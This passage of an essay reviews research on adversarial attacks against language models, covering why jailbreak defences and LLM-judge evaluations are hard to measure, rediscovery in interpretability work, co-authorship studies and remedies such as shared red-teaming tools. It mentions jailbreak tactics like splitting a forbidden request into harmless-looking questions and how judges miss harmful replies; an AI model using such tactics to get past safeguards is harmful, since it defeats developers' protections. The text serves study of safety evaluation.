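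In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) add that testers often broke such defences with standard attacks that already existed when the defences came out. The paper attributes this to a preoccupation with improving benchmark numbers at the expense of rigorous testing, a problem that more reading would not have solved.

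In a 2019 talk, *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini compared the progress of GANs between 2014 and 2017 with six years of work on adversarial examples, which he called "less impressive". Both fields probably began with an independent rediscovery, so rediscovery can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that anyone can see when a generated face has improved, but a bad defence looks good until somebody finds the right attack.

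### Harder problems under old names

Some of the most pessimistic critics of adversarial machine learning have spent years testing its defences. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), including Carlini and Tramèr, argue that another decade of work in the field may fail to produce meaningful progress. The version they presented at ICML in 2026 is subtitled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

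"Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate" argues that the problems posed by attacks on language models are harder to define, solve, and evaluate than the older ones about images. It supports these claims with six case studies, including one on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce something its developers have forbidden.

Attacks on language models are harder to define than attacks on image classifiers. An image's correct label depends on its content, so researchers could limit what an attacker may change. If the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. A rule against giving bomb-making instructions applies whatever the prompt, so there is no natural limit on what the attacker may write. Some studies also let the attacker retrain the model. There is no formal definition of a harmful reply either.

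Gradients are a poor guide to changing words in an attack, as they were for text GANs. Rando and colleagues point out that people were still finding better attacks than automated methods could. That evidence is now dated because GPT-Red has outdone human red teamers, though it did so on prompt injection, where a program can often check whether the attack succeeded.

Researchers usually have another language model judge whether a reply is harmful, and a defence may miss the same harmful replies as that judge. Suppose 50 of 100 attacks get a harmful reply, and the judge misses one harmful reply in five. If the defence blocks only the replies the judge would flag, it stops 40 of the 50. The judge misses the ten that get through, so the researchers report that no attack succeeded.

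Machine unlearning is another case study, in which the same name came to refer to a different problem. The term first meant removing the influence of a particular training example, for which exact methods exist. Now it often means removing everything a model could use to help build a biological weapon while keeping its knowledge of biology. The earlier work doesn't provide a solution to this newer problem.

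Old tests don't always carry over to new kinds of model. An attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, so a defence that survives such an attack has probably been tested badly. Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check doesn't work for language models because, at the time, even unlimited automated attacks often failed on models that people could break by hand. Researchers could therefore learn little about a defence from a failed attack.

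Rando and colleagues blame harder problems and poor evaluation rather than forgotten history. Forgetting may also have contributed, since many people who built language-model defences tested them as weakly as their predecessors had tested image defences. But the harder problems would have remained even if everyone had known the history, which weakens the first and third premises.

Rando and colleagues also answer several objections:

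- Researchers may be struggling because they have finally moved from toy problems to real ones. This would explain slow progress, but it would not make the results easier to measure.
- Jailbreaks may be easier to prevent than image attacks, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs. But an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions.
- Several layers of protection may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that these layers protect users, but warn that complicated, secret systems are hard for outsiders to test.
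- Newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but see little improvement against the worst ones.

The last objection has gained support since they wrote. GPT-5.6 resisted attacks much better than earlier models. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, noted in June that Anthropic still reported no universal jailbreak of its Claude Mythos model and classed one known jailbreak as potentially narrow. The claim of "not making any progress" is therefore too strong for typical attacks, but it may still be right about the worst case, because one narrow jailbreak is enough for an attacker who wants what it unlocks.

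### Complaints from inside the field

Some safety researchers say their field pays too little attention to older work. Casper (2023), in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research*, wrote that safety researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of research. He had often heard them advise newcomers to start projects rather than focus on reading.

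His most detailed example is about neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. Safety researchers called these neurons "polysemantic" and used "superposition" for the way a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had been studying much the same problem since 2012 under the name "entanglement".

Casper concedes that the people who popularised the newer terms seem to have known the older literature, and that they discussed it much more fully in 2022. This was therefore mostly renaming, and the main harm would be that someone who searches for one term misses methods published under the other. In 2022, for instance, safety researchers made neurons compete so that each would respond to fewer things. They said little about earlier uses of such competition, although a well-known image network had used a form of it in 2012.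 Casper doesn't show that drawing on this earlier work would have got them further.

One commenter thought "reinventing" far too strong a word for some of Casper's examples, and another argued that reinventing and reframing ideas is valuable in itself. A third supported Casper with another example, saying that the safety community had not engaged deeply with Atticus Geiger and colleagues' research on testing explanations of a network. That gap had narrowed two years later, when Geiger and Casper both co-wrote Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues' *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) with researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

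Some alignment researchers also complain that their work doesn't "stack". Each talented newcomer starts a new line of research, so quadrupling the number of researchers doesn't cut the time needed to a quarter. This differs from rediscovery, because people who pursue new directions are not repeating one another.

Splitting researchers across separate approaches may not be a problem while nobody knows which one will work. If ten approaches each have an independent 10% chance of success, ten people who try one each have a 65% chance that at least one works. If they all join the same project, they may finish sooner, but their chance stays close to 10%. The benefit of splitting up shrinks if several of them are unknowingly trying the same approach, and the obvious way to find out is to read one another's work.

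### Who works with whom

Co-authorship gives a rough measure of how separate two research communities are. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They separated AI safety, which includes work on robustness and catastrophic risk, from AI ethics, which includes work on fairness and accountability. About 83% of collaborations stayed within one community.

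They then shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors, without changing who had worked with whom, to see what chance would produce.

| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Safety–ethics pairs connected by five co-authorship links or fewer | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest paths between the communities that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same, after removing the 100 best-connected authors | 0.0% | 0.0% |

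The first row shows that the two communities are further apart than they would be by chance. Roytburg and Miller also call the connections between them fragile because they depend on a few people. The other two rows give that claim little support, since the shuffled network depends on a few people almost as much. Co-authorship networks probably depend on a few people whenever a field has some very prolific authors.

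The forgotten methods in the nine cases came from complexity theory, economics, computer security and evolutionary computation, so a similar study of those fields would be more informative. Roytburg and Miller also acknowledge that co-authorship misses people who use each other's work without writing papers together.

*What holds AI safety together?*, a smaller analysis of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025, found that the leading AI companies were surprisingly insular and that a few people with several affiliations held the network together. The social science students who wrote it were still asking readers to check their data, but the second finding fits several of the cases, where a few people, such as Carlini and Shafi Goldwasser, brought methods from one field to another.

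### What a second discovery is worth

Independent discovery can be evidence that an idea is sound. Researchers in game theory, coevolution and robot planning all found reasons to keep old opponents, which suggests that the method is useful beyond any one problem.

The value of this evidence depends on how independent the discoveries were. Suppose research groups adopt 60% of the sound ideas they consider and 20% of the worthless ones. If an idea starts with an even chance of being sound, that chance rises to 75% when one group adopts it and to 90% when a second group adopts it independently. If the second group only followed the first, the chance stays at 75%.

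Schwinn and colleagues say their findings are reinforced by those of Rando and colleagues, who independently reached similar conclusions at about the same time. But both groups relied on many of the same published failures, so their agreement adds less support than separate evidence would. People working independently can also make the same mistake, such as taking a stalled attack for a strong defence.

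A new name may also mark a real change of purpose. "Evasion" implies an attacker with something to gain, but Szegedy's group had found a weakness in networks that nobody was attacking. Debate, unlike earlier refereed games, has a human judge, which rules out methods such as Shamir's arithmetic on truth values.

Other ideas were held back by slow computers, a delay that more careful reading of earlier work could not have prevented. In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Self-play with neural networks is the clearest example. At TD-Gammon's rate of about 400 games an hour, AlphaZero's 44 million chess games would have taken more than 12 years, even without the search before each move.

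Hardware explains much less about the other delays. The spam researchers of 2004 used ordinary computers, and the theorems about refereed games needed no computer.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Shared tools can remove errors that nobody would find by reading old papers. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) introduced a common toolbox for testing language models. Its developers found bugs in existing tools, and fixing these alone raised attack success rates by up to 28%, so some models had probably looked safer than they were. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found another error in 47% of the security papers it covered, which drew conclusions about one model from tests on a different one.

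Shared benchmarks are less certain to help, because they can standardise a bad measurement. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, list small datasets and unreliable evaluation among the reasons it can be impossible to compare defences fairly. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes that model judges do not measure robustness reliably. Benchmarks also encourage researchers to focus on raising their scores, which Schwinn and colleagues think is what went wrong before. They still want benchmarks, but with narrower goals, such as measuring one type of harm at a time. Rando and colleagues similarly recommend well-defined problems for scientific work, and separate standards for papers that expose a real-world danger.

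Adaptive evaluation has the best record of finding bad defences, although people still propose them. It also takes skilled work and can miss flaws. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that red teaming regularly fails to find problems before release, so companies must make decisions on incomplete evidence. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) created *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark that tests whether language models can break image defences on their own. If models become good at this, researchers could use them to attack each new defence before publishing it.

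Surveys have a weaker record. Biggio and Roli described the older security research in 2018, but seven years later a dozen language-model defences still failed against adaptive attacks. Roytburg and Miller propose joint conferences for safety and ethics researchers, but these are largely untested.

Joint theory work has had at least one clear success. Three outside researchers repaired prover-estimator debate, and their repair connected it to older complexity theory and led to a simpler protocol. A citation alone would probably not have been enough, because someone had to recognise the old idea inside a new proof.

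Machine literature search could make such recognition less dependent on luck, because a researcher can describe a method without knowing what another field calls it. Models have found forgotten solutions in mathematics this way. In Gupta and Pruthi's test, the models' weakness was finding the right paper, though newer models may do better. A search takes little effort compared with a research project, but an empty result is weak evidence that an idea is new.
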